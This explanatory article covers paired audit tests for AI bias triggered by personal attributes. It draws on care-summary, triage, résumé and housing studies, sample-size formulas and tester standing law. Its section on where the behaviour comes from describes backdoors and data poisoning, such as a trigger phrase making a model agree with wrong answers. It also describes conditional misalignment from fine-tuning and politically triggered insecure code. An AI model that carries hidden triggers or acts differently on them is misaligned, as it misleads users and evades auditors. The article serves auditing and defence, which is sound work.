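# Paired Audit Tests for AI Behaviour Triggered by Personal Attributes

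## What attribute-triggered behaviour is and how a paired test exposes it

An AI system shows attribute-triggered behaviour when its output changes because of a feature that has no bearing on the task, such as a job applicant's name, a patient's sex, a caller's accent or the location of the company that ordered a piece of code. The usual way to find such behaviour is a paired test, in which an auditor submits two inputs that differ only in that feature and compares the outputs. Discrimination researchers developed the method to study how employers and landlords treat people, long before language models existed. Auditors now use it on software that summarises care records, sorts patients by urgency and writes programs.

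Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 written assessments of older people from a London local authority and prepared two otherwise identical versions of each, one about a man and one about a woman. Language models then summarised both. One assessment concerned an 84-year-old living alone. In the summaries by Gemma, a model Google released in 2024, Mr Smith had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while Mrs Smith was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

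Neither summary would look wrong to a reader who saw it alone. A person can have a complicated medical history and still wash and dress without help, so the two summaries may both be true of the same record. They differ in which facts they include. Rickman searched summaries from four models for 54 medical terms that the originals lacked and found 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's differences came mostly from omitting information from the summaries about women.

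An ordinary mistake in a note is easier to catch than attribute-triggered behaviour. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors by three AI scribes (programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note), includes a case in which a patient recalled a diabetes reading of about 7.7% but the note said 7.0%. A clinician who remembers the conversation can correct that before signing. But the clinician can't notice that Mrs Smith's summary would have contained the word "complex" if she had been a man, because that summary doesn't exist unless someone creates it for comparison.

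### Attributes, cues and triggers

An attribute is a feature of a person or organisation that should not affect the task. A model receives only a cue, the concrete signal that conveys the attribute. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two kinds of cue for the same attributes. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) worked with hospital notes in which some sentences state a patient's race and others hint at it, such as a record that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. Needing an interpreter also means that doctor and patient did not share a language, which could reasonably change how much weight a reader gives to the history. A stated label avoids this problem, but a model that ignores the label may still react to the name or the interpreter, so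 a result holds only for the cue the auditor used.

Building a clean pair therefore takes care. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, the two versions of a case differed in the patient's gender and first name, while the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies stayed the same. The auditors left 22 cases unpaired because swapping the gender would have made no clinical sense, as with pregnancy or testicular pain. Because gender and name changed together, the auditors needed extra runs to separate their effects. They also ran a version without either that kept only the patient's age.

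The trigger is the input condition that switches the behaviour on, and it can be a single attribute or a combination. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same neurological symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea, visual disturbances) and varied only the patient's stated age and gender, with 30 runs per combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young men to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and young women in 6.7%. For GPT-5.4-mini the figures were 66.7% and 6.7%. At age 65 the gap disappeared in all three models. The trigger was being both young and female, so an audit that tested only older patients would have missed it.

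Wong's case also shows that people can disagree about whether an attribute has "no bearing on the task". The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that is associated with women of childbearing age, so sex is relevant to the diagnosis. Wong objects that sex should not also have lowered the urgency, because the models rated the symptoms about equally severe for everyone. That seems right for these symptoms, but comparing the outputs does not establish it. Someone has to decide what the task is and which features may legitimately influence it before a difference counts as a fault.

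### What the test measures

Suppose an auditor has *n* cases and can score each output as a number, for example 1 if the system recommends urgent referral and 0 if it does not. Write *Y<sub>i</sub>(a)* for the score of case *i* when it carries attribute *a*, and *Y<sub>i</sub>(b)* for the score of the same case with attribute *b*. The paired test estimates the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i(a)-Y_i(b)\bigr]$$

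The two versions of a case are identical except for the attribute, so subtracting one result from the other removes the effect of other differences between patients. Comparing the men and women in a hospital's files lacks this advantage because they also differ in age, illness and much else.

In an invented example with 200 pairs, only the man gets the urgent referral in 12 pairs, only the woman does in 4, and the two outcomes agree in the other 184. The average difference is 8 out of 200, or 4 percentage points in favour of men. An average can hide harms that run in opposite directions. If the split had been 8 and 8, the average difference would have been zero, although changing the patient's sex would still have changed the outcome in 16 pairs.

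Rickman starts from a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which looks at each individual. For a person with actual attribute *a* and remaining characteristics *x*, it requires

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}=y \mid A=a, X=x)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}=y \mid A=a, X=x)$$

for every possible output *y* and every alternative attribute *a′*. In words, each possible output must be exactly as likely for this person as it would have been had only the attribute been different. The definition is about probabilities because a system may not give one fixed answer even to one fixed person. With free text there is a further difficulty, since two summaries do not subtract. Rickman compared word counts, themes and the emotional tone of the sentences instead.

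### Why one input gets several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a temperature of zero in theory removes the randomness, because the software then always picks the most likely token.

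In practice the answers can still vary. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers usually process many users' requests together in batches, and according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the size and shape of the batch can alter how the server carries out the arithmetic. The effect usually goes unnoticed, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit can flip the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores. Every later token then builds on a different word. In a close case, whether a patient gets "urgent" or "routine" can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

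The auditor therefore needs to measure the noise floor, which is how often the system changes its answer when given the same input again. In the invented example, 16 of 200 pairs disagreed, or 8%. If the system also changes its answer on 8% of resubmissions, the number of disagreements is not evidence that gender affected the answers. The direction of the disagreements might be, since noise should favour men and women equally often. But a fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split of 12 to 4 or more uneven about 8 times in 100.

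By this standard, the two summaries of the 84-year-old prove very little, because Gemma might have written a different summary of Mr Smith if asked again. Rickman's conclusion is based on the whole collection, in which Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure under the same procedure, so the rewriting of the records and the counting of the words are unlikely to explain Gemma's result.

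### Where the behaviour comes from

A paired test needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing a model's internals or its training data. Outsiders can therefore run one, but they are limited in what they can learn because models with quite different training histories can produce the same outputs.

The most familiar cause of attribute-triggered behaviour is training data. A model trained on human writing picks up the associations in it, including accurate ones that it then applies where they do not belong. Wong explains the triage gap this way. Such training does not always produce a measurable bias, as Llama 3's results on the care records show, so it is worth testing the particular model a service intends to use.

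Attribute-triggered behaviour may also be a side effect of training for something else. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, four-fifths of them harmless dishes without fish and one-fifth fish dishes with a deliberately poisonous ingredient. They then asked it matched everyday questions and measured how often its answers were misaligned, their term for harmful or hostile replies of the kind that narrow training on bad examples can produce. The rate was 0% when the user was bored on a road trip and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. For a question about making a quick buck, it rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The training data contained only recipes, and the model did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness. The experiment was artificial and its trigger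 was a topic, but the mechanism doesn't seem to require a topic. If the bad examples in a training set share a nationality or an employer, that attribute could plausibly become the trigger.

Finally, someone may have planted the behaviour as a backdoor, which means they deliberately trained it into the model so that it appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model is trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker inserts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" into some of the training examples and changes their target answers so that the model agrees with the user. After training, the model still tells most people that the capital of Peru is Lima, but if the question begins with the phrase and the user proposes Quito, it agrees that the capital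 is Quito. A working backdoor of this type succeeds on nearly every triggered prompt without changing accuracy on ordinary prompts, which stayed at about 88% in this case.

A trigger can be a nonsense phrase, which is unlikely to turn up by accident, but it can also be a subject. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, distinguish triggers made of specific words from triggers based on meaning, such as any request about a certain politician. They point out that the model's own builder may plant the trigger. A trigger can also be a personal attribute. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made speech models that misbehave when they hear one particular person's ordinary voice but work normally for nearly everyone else. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, planted triggers in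 models that read clinical notes. A secret loyalty, in which a model covertly favours a person or company, can also be triggered in these ways.

An auditor who finds a difference between paired outputs cannot tell from the outputs which of these histories produced it. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases at baseline and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The firm could not establish why. It thought it unlikely that the developer had trained the model to write insecure code for such customers, and suggested a side effect of political training, similar to what happened with the fish recipes. But a planted rule that fired only some of the time could have produced the same percentages. Evidence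 of what the developer intended lies in training records, internal messages and testimony.

Access to a model's internals helps only to a limited extent. Hu and colleagues located individual units in three open models that responded to racial and ethnic cues, then forced those units to work in the opposite direction. Some biased predictions changed, but substantial effects remained. Even a complete map of the units would not show whether anyone had intended them to be there.

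### Small shifts and rare failures

Gemma's summaries of the care records differ slightly by sex, and the difference is spread over many cases. Rickman generated six summaries of different lengths for each version of a record, or 3,702 for each sex. The word "complex" appeared 167 times in the summaries about men and 105 times in those about women, or roughly 4.5 and 2.8 uses per hundred summaries. Fifty pairs would have yielded about two uses against one, too few to draw a conclusion from. Detecting an effect this small requires many pairs that test the same attribute, and halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number required.

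The speech models that Krčo and colleagues built fail in the opposite way. They get almost everything wrong for the targeted speaker, but the average across the whole population hardly changes. If a system always fails one user in 10,000 and treats the rest correctly, its overall error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points. An auditor drawing users at random would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of including the affected person. An auditor who already had access to that person's voice would need only a few recordings. Adding more pairs of the usual kind would help very little here, because they don't vary the right attribute.

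Some behaviour appears only with a particular cue, and rarely even then. The model trained on fish recipes misbehaved only when given a sea-related cue, and it still answered normally about 96 times in 100. An auditor who guessed the cue and asked that question once would most likely have seen nothing wrong. Asking it 20 times would have given a 58% chance of at least one bad answer. Dubiński and colleagues sampled each question 100 times.

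With a fixed number of queries, testing more attributes therefore leaves fewer pairs for each. Ten thousand queries allow 5,000 pairs on patient sex, or ten pairs on each of 500 attributes. The 5,000 pairs would very probably reveal a 4-point gap in referrals like the one in the invented example, but would miss a model that fails only for one named politician. Ten pairs per attribute would be too few to detect the 4-point gap, but would reveal the failure for the politician if the auditor had included that name.

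## Résumé tests: how economists learned to measure discrimination with matched applications

Employers know things about job applicants that researchers do not. Two people in a survey may have the same schooling and years of work, but the one who got the job may have interviewed better. Economists who used surveys to compare the employment of Black and white Americans could therefore never be sure they were comparing otherwise similar applicants. Some researchers responded by sending testers to pose as applicants so they could measure how employers treated them. They matched a Black or Hispanic tester with a white one on height, age, dialect and dress, coached the two for several days and sent both to apply for the same jobs. The minority testers did worse on average. But coaching doesn't make two people identical, and the testers knew what the study was about. They were also expensive, so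 a study could include only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could determine the result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent employers résumés from fictitious applicants. They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped them between the study's two cities, so that a Boston job seeker's résumé went to Chicago employers with Chicago schools and workplaces written in. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool and added a few extras, such as volunteering or a foreign language, to the stronger ones. For most advertisements, they picked two résumés from each pool and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 résumés, half with each kind of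 name, in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was roughly as large as the increase in callbacks from eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. The gap was no smaller among employers who described themselves as equal opportunity employers.

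Each employer received similar but not identical résumés, since it would have noticed the same résumé under two names. In any single comparison, the white-named résumé might have been the better one. Random assignment of names meant that, over the whole study, each name group got the better résumé about equally often. An auditor of a language model can usually do without random assignment, because a model that keeps no memory between requests can receive the same résumé under both names.

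### How the gap varied between employers

Researchers can learn little about any one employer from an average over 1,300 advertisements. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed their experiment to measure discrimination at individual companies. They chose 108 large firms and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. For each job, they planned to send four pairs of applications over several days, with one Black and one white name in each pair, for a total of 1,000 applications per firm. Some vacancies closed early and some firms missed part of the study, so the final count was 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

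Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The average gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the contact rate for Black names, compared with 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. Most of this difference arises because employers in the later study contacted about three times as large a share of applicants. The two gaps are much closer in percentage points.

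The gap varied widely between firms. Even 108 identical firms would show different gaps by chance, so Kline and colleagues measured how much the observed gaps varied and subtracted the variation due to chance. The remaining standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. They estimated that the fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5%.

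Applicants with male and female names had almost exactly the same contact rate overall because gaps at different firms ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. The standard deviation of the gender gap across firms was 2.7 percentage points. Clothing retailers contacted applicants with male names 6.1 points less often, while two wholesalers of durable goods contacted those with female names 3.4 points less often.

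This unevenness bears on an older criticism of audits. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argued that audits measure discrimination by the average firm, whereas the discrimination workers meet in the market depends on the marginal firm, because workers can avoid the worst employers. That is easier if workers know which employers those are. Kline and colleagues suggest that job seekers may well know that clothing shops prefer women, but can less easily tell which companies disfavour Black applicants. A patient has even less opportunity to avoid a discriminatory triage system if the hospital has bought only one.

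If researchers test 108 firms individually at a 5% threshold, about five will appear to discriminate by chance even if none do. In the experiment, 31 firms crossed that threshold for race. Kline and colleagues then applied a stricter procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged firms that don't actually discriminate. At a rate of 5%, it identified 23 firms, of which at least 22 should really have a gap. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. Anyone who tests one model for a hundred attributes needs the same kind of correction for the same reason.

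### How many pairs a test needs

The evidence in a paired test comes from the cases where the two groups are treated differently. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, 1,103 of the 1,323 advertisements led to no callbacks, and another 63 led to equal numbers for the two groups. These employers may or may not have cared about race, but their responses favoured neither group. The other 157 advertisements were discordant, with employers favouring white names in 111 and Black names in 46. A fair coin tossed 157 times would give a split this uneven less than once in a million attempts.

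Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, include it in a method for auditing software that ranks job candidates. They point out that common fairness toolkits are not designed for paired data, so an auditor who relies on them loses the extra precision that pairing provides.

To plan a test, let *s* be the share of pairs that are discordant and *d* the true difference between the two groups. A pair scores +1 if only the first version gets the favourable outcome, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the outcomes agree. The scores average *d*. The squared score is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other, so it averages *s*, and the variance of one score is *s* − *d*². Over *n* independent pairs, the average score has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of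 √((*s* − *d*²)/*n*). If there is no true difference, the standard error is √(*s*/*n*).

An auditor working at the 5% level reports a difference when the average score lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about one time in 20. To have an 80% probability of crossing that line, the auditor needs the true difference to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

$$d = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{s-d^2}{n}}$$

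Solving for *n* gives the number of pairs:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{s} + 0.84\sqrt{s-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose the difference is 2 points, so *d* = 0.02, and 10% of pairs are discordant. The bracket comes to 0.620 + 0.265 = 0.885. Squaring it gives 0.783, and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 1,960 pairs. About 196 of them would be discordant, and the auditor would be looking for a split of about 118 to 78. If 30% of pairs are discordant, the same difference requires about 5,900 pairs and produces a split of about 940 to 820. The extra disagreements go both ways, which makes the small imbalance harder to detect.

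| True difference | Pairs needed if 10% are discordant | Pairs needed if 30% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 5,900 |
| 4 points | 490 | 1,470 |

Pairing saves a lot of work, even though these numbers look large. Suppose a triage system refers about half of all patients urgently, and an auditor compares separate groups of men and women. The auditor would need about 9,800 patients of each sex to detect a 2-percentage-point difference.

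An auditor with a fixed budget can rearrange the formula to find the minimum detectable effect, which for small differences is about 2.8√(*s*/*n*). With a thousand pairs, 10% of them discordant, an audit would reliably detect a gap of 2.8 percentage points. With a hundred pairs, the minimum rises to about 9 points, so nearly all of the ten or so discordant pairs would have to favour the same group. Yashwant and colleagues demonstrate their method on 100 base candidates. That is enough to show that the software runs, but finding no significant gap in a sample that small is weak evidence that a system is fair.

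The same calculation explains why Kline and colleagues could name so few firms. The standard error of their overall gap was 0.17 points over about 41,800 pairs, which implies that roughly 12% of pairs were discordant. A firm that received all 500 of its pairs would need a true gap of about 4.3 points, twice the average, for an ordinary test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Many of the 85 firms not named probably have gaps too small for the experiment to detect. Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 firms favoured white names at least slightly.

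The auditor has to guess *s* before the test or estimate it from a small pilot. For a language model, *s* includes the noise floor, so a noisier system needs more pairs. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent, which is false when several are repeated runs of one case. It uses a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few discordant pairs. In the earlier invented example, with a split of 12 to 4, the approximation gives a p-value just under 5%, but the exact coin-toss calculation gives about 8%.

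### What the employer cannot see

A large enough sample rules out chance but does not settle what the gap means. In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection to how the gap is interpreted, which applies even to perfectly matched résumés. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains the objection and proposes a remedy.

Suppose an employer calls an applicant back if the applicant's expected productivity exceeds some bar *c*. Productivity has one part that the résumé shows, *βx*, and another that it does not. The employer believes that the hidden part is the same on average for Black and white applicants but that it varies more in one group. Let *σ<sub>W</sub>* and *σ<sub>B</sub>* be its spread in each group, and let *γ* be any penalty the employer applies to Black applicants as such. If the hidden part follows a bell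 curve, the callback probabilities are

$$P_W = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta x - c}{\sigma_W}\right), \qquad P_B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta x + \gamma - c}{\sigma_B}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Now set the penalty *γ* to zero, and let the spread be 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. If the résumés fall one unit short of the bar, an applicant needs an unusually good hidden part to clear it, and more white applicants have one. The callback rates are 25% and 16%. If the résumés are one unit above the bar, only an unusually bad hidden part can sink an applicant, and the rates become 75% and 84%. A researcher would find discrimination against Black applicants in the first case and in their favour in the second, although the employer applied no penalty in either. Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where none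 exists and can also hide it where it does.

Neumark's remedy works because the spread also affects how much credentials matter. An extra year of experience changes *βx* by the same amount for everyone, but the formula divides that amount by the spread, so the extra year changes the callback rate less in the group with the larger spread. If the study includes both stronger and weaker résumés, the researcher can compare how much credentials help each group, work out the ratio of the two spreads, and solve for *γ*. Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied résumé quality for other reasons, so Neumark could apply the method to their data.

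Credentials had helped Black applicants less, which on this reading means that employers saw a larger spread among them in qualities the résumés did not show. The estimated ratio of Black to white spread was between 1.15 and 1.37 in the main analyses, though none of these values differed significantly from 1. Because most of the résumés fell short of the standard for a callback, a larger spread would have raised Black callback rates and partly concealed the penalty. Neumark estimated that the penalty alone would lower those rates by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, compared with 3 points before the correction. These estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, so they are much better evidence that employers penalised Black names than of how large the penalty was.

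The remedy assumes that employers value a credential equally whoever holds it. An employer who discounts a Black applicant's honours degree would show the same weak response to credentials that a difference in spread produces, and that discounting would itself be discrimination. Neumark offers a partial check. If only the spread differs, the effect of every credential should shrink by the same proportion. The data were consistent with this, but such a test can miss real departures from it.

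Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten earlier experiments. The housing results held up. In the labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may reflect the correction's imprecision, since it made the standard error about six times larger in Neumark's analysis. Still, the results changed enough to weaken the impression that every résumé test finds the same thing.

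Part of this objection does not apply when the auditor supplies the model's entire input. There is no applicant behind the text, so the output cannot depend on a tester's manner or on facts about a candidate that the auditor hasn't seen. If the outputs differ by more than the noise floor, the cue caused the difference. The auditor can show that the attribute changed the result without separating a penalty from a guess about hidden qualities.

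The result still depends on which cases the auditor chooses. A model may have learned from its training data that one group's records are more variable, and may fill the gaps in a short note accordingly. With a yes-or-no cut-off, that could favour men in mild cases and women in severe ones, so a test that used only mild cases would misrepresent the system. The auditor should include cases well below, close to and well above the cut-off. Yashwant and colleagues do something similar by including candidates who do not fit the job, which lets them detect unjustified promotions as well as unjustified demotions. If the system also reports a score or probability, comparing those values avoids much of the difficulty. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as price quotes, which have no threshold.

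Auditors can also lose control of the input. A hiring product may add an applicant's earlier applications or other stored data to the text the auditor submits. A language model asked to write the second version of a résumé may make changes beyond the intended one. Yashwant and colleagues warn that this rewriting can alter how qualified the candidate seems, so they generate a neutral résumé first and add the attribute in a separate step, with instructions to preserve the qualifications. When the cue is only a name or a pronoun, find-and-replace is safer, and a line-by-line comparison of the two texts will show any other changes.

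### What a name signals besides race

Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the names on résumés, but employers can infer more than race from a name. Social class is the most obvious rival explanation for their results. In Massachusetts birth records, 97% of white girls named Emily had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 56% of Black girls named Lakisha. An employer who cared only about class could therefore have produced a racial gap.

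If class explained the gap in callbacks, names from better-educated families should get more callbacks within each racial group. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that these names tended to get slightly fewer, whether the applicants were Black women, Black men, white women or white men. Kenya and Latonya, for example, had similar callback rates (8.7% and 9.1%), although 70% of the Kenyas and 31% of the Latonyas had mothers who had finished high school. If the names had mainly signalled poverty, a better address might also have helped Black applicants more than white ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that a better neighbourhood raised callbacks but did not help Black applicants more.

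The evidence from individual names is thin, because each group had only nine first names, and each woman's name appeared on about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. Kline and colleagues repeated the check with 19 first names per group and far more applications, and also found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex. This makes it unlikely that employers were responding to small differences in the social class that names suggest. Some employers may still assume that everyone with a distinctively Black name is poor, but an applicant who loses an interview for that reason loses it because of a racial cue.

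Names also go in and out of fashion, so a pair that differs in race may also differ in apparent age. Bertrand and Mullainathan limited this by choosing both sets of names from babies born between 1974 and 1979. Kline and colleagues used names common in the same birth years and gave each applicant a random date of birth, which let them measure the effect of age directly. Applicants over 40 had a contact rate 0.6 percentage points lower. Even if every Black name had made the applicant seem over 40, that would explain less than a third of the racial gap.

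Birth records don't show what race a reader infers from a name, so Bertrand and Mullainathan tested their candidate names in public places in Chicago. They asked 30 people about each name, with "White", "African-American", "Other" and "Cannot Tell" as the possible answers, and dropped names that people did not readily associate with a race. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were distinctively Black in the records, but many people did not perceive them that way. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation but decided that this would convey too much else about the applicant.

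When auditing a language model, what matters is how the model perceives each name. An auditor can ask the model to guess the race, sex, age and social class of a person with each name, then choose pairs that differ in guessed race but match on the rest. These guesses are only a rough guide, because the model's answer to a direct question may differ from what affects its decisions, and two names for the same group can have different effects. Using many names per group and reporting the results for each helps show whether a gap holds across the group or comes from a single name.

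## Housing testers and the law: who may test, what a test proves and who must test

Fair housing groups in the United States used paired testers to sue particular landlords, whereas the economists who sent out fictitious résumés wanted to measure discrimination across a labour market. A US federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning someone who has suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could put right. Testers' standing was open to question because they don't want the apartment and so seem to lose nothing by being turned away.

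The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), a nonprofit in Richmond, Virginia, sent a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester, Kent Willis, to find out whether Havens Realty was steering Black renters away from apartments that it offered to white ones. HOME and the two testers sued, together with Paul Coles, a Black man who really was looking for a home. Their complaint alleged that Havens told Coleman four times that it had no apartments available, but told Willis that it had vacancies. Coles said he got the same false answer as Coleman.

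The Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a dwelling is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as giving everyone a right to truthful information about housing, whatever they intend to do with it. Coleman alleged that she had received false information, which is the injury the Act describes. She could bring a claim even though she may have expected the lie and did not intend to rent. Willis had received the truth, so he had no claim as a tester.

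However, the Court held that Coleman's claim as a tester came too late, because the Act then required people to sue within 180 days and Havens had given her the false answers earlier than that. HOME, which ran a housing counselling and referral service, could still pursue its own claim, which alleged that the steering had impaired this work and drained its resources. Coleman and Willis could also still try to prove that steering had deprived them of the benefits of living in an integrated neighbourhood.

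Willis's visits were essential evidence, because without them Havens could have argued that the building was full when Coleman asked. But only the tester who was treated worse had a legal claim. This is a problem for software audits, in which one person usually submits both halves of every pair.

### Later limits on testers

In *Kyra Kyles and Lolita Pierce v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered whether the same reasoning covered job applicants. In 1995, the Legal Assistance Foundation of Chicago sent two résumés to Guardian, which had advertised for a receptionist. Guardian telephoned the white applicant three times and never answered the Black applicant, whose credentials were at least as good. The foundation then sent two Black college students, Kyles and Pierce, to apply in person, each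 paired with a white tester. Guardian offered the job to both white testers. It told Kyles that it hadn't decided whom to call back and told Pierce that it was "running behind", and neither heard from it again.

The Seventh Circuit held that Kyles and Pierce could sue under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, even though they had agreed in advance to refuse any offer. Title VII forbids employers to classify applicants by race in any way that would tend to deprive someone of an opportunity, so an applicant who is passed over for her race suffers an injury even if she would have turned the job down. They could not sue under section 1981, an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts, because they had promised never to sign one with Guardian.

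The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider whether testers may sue in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, looked for hotel websites that lacked the accessibility information required by federal rules, and sued the owners. She had filed about 600 such suits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court's first opinion of the term dismisses hotel disability 'tester' case* (2023), and had no plan to stay at the Maine inn in this case. Laufer could cite *Havens*, since she too had been denied information that the law entitled her to. The inn's owner could cite *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which held that a statutory violation gives a plaintiff standing only if the plaintiff suffered concrete harm. The cases also differ because Coleman said Havens lied to her because she was Black, whereas Laufer saw the same web page as everyone else.

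The Court declared the case moot without choosing between these arguments. Laufer had dropped her pending suits after a court sanctioned her lawyer for defrauding hotels in settlement negotiations, as Dykema's *Court Dismisses Acheson for Mootness* (2024) explains. The justices said they might take up the question in another case, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Ducks Hotel's Challenge to Disability Access Tester's Right to Sue* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas would have ruled against Laufer. The Federalist Society's *ADA Testers Can Keep Testing for Now* quotes his view that checking compliance is a job for government officials, not for a private person whose own rights have not been violated.

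A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for organisations to establish standing. *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) concerned medical associations that opposed the government's relaxed rules on an abortion drug. They argued that, like HOME, they had diverted money and staff to respond, in their case by commissioning studies and informing the public. The Court unanimously held that a group with no other injury "cannot spend its way into standing". It called *Havens* an unusual case that it had been careful not to extend. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Clarifies Organizational Standing in FDA-Related Ruling* concludes that groups may now have to show harm to their "core business activities", as opposed to their advocacy. A nonprofit that pays for 10,000 queries to a triage model and finds a bias has spent money on gathering information, the kind of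 expense the Court rejected as a basis for standing. A patient helpline would have a better case if the model's bad advice were causing a sharp rise in its calls.

### A fictitious patient or an automated query

In each of these cases, a real person or a group that ran a service claimed the injury. In *Kyles*, the foundation first sent a résumé for a Black applicant and got no reply, but the plaintiffs were the two women who later went to Guardian's office. A fictitious patient cannot sue, and it is hard to say what an auditor who submits both versions of a case from one account has lost, since the auditor receives both answers.

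A human tester's position would be closer to Coleman's. Suppose a woman opens an account with an online triage service in her own name, describes a set of symptoms and is told to wait, while a man who describes the same symptoms is told to go to hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars a health programme with federal funding from subjecting an individual to discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, age and disability. This wording resembles the broad right in Title VII more than the narrow one in section 1981, so a court that followed the Seventh Circuit could plausibly let her sue. She might win very little, because the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under this statute in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), and a tester who wanted no treatment has few other losses to claim.

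Paired tests of medical software are therefore more likely to reach a court as evidence in a case that someone else could bring, such as a patient who was actually sent home or a regulator. The Seventh Circuit noted that discrimination is often hard to prove, especially in hiring, and that evidence from testers is frequently valuable and sometimes indispensable. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, took a similar view in 1996, when it issued guidance that testers and the organisations that send them may challenge discrimination they meet during a test.

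### Legal risks for the auditor

Testing usually involves deception, and the company being tested may object. Guardian counterclaimed against Kyles and Pierce for fraud because they had pretended to want the job. The trial judge declined to rule on the counterclaim after she dismissed the women's own claims. Roos argues in *No Harm, No Fraud* that such fraud claims against employment testers are invalid under state law.

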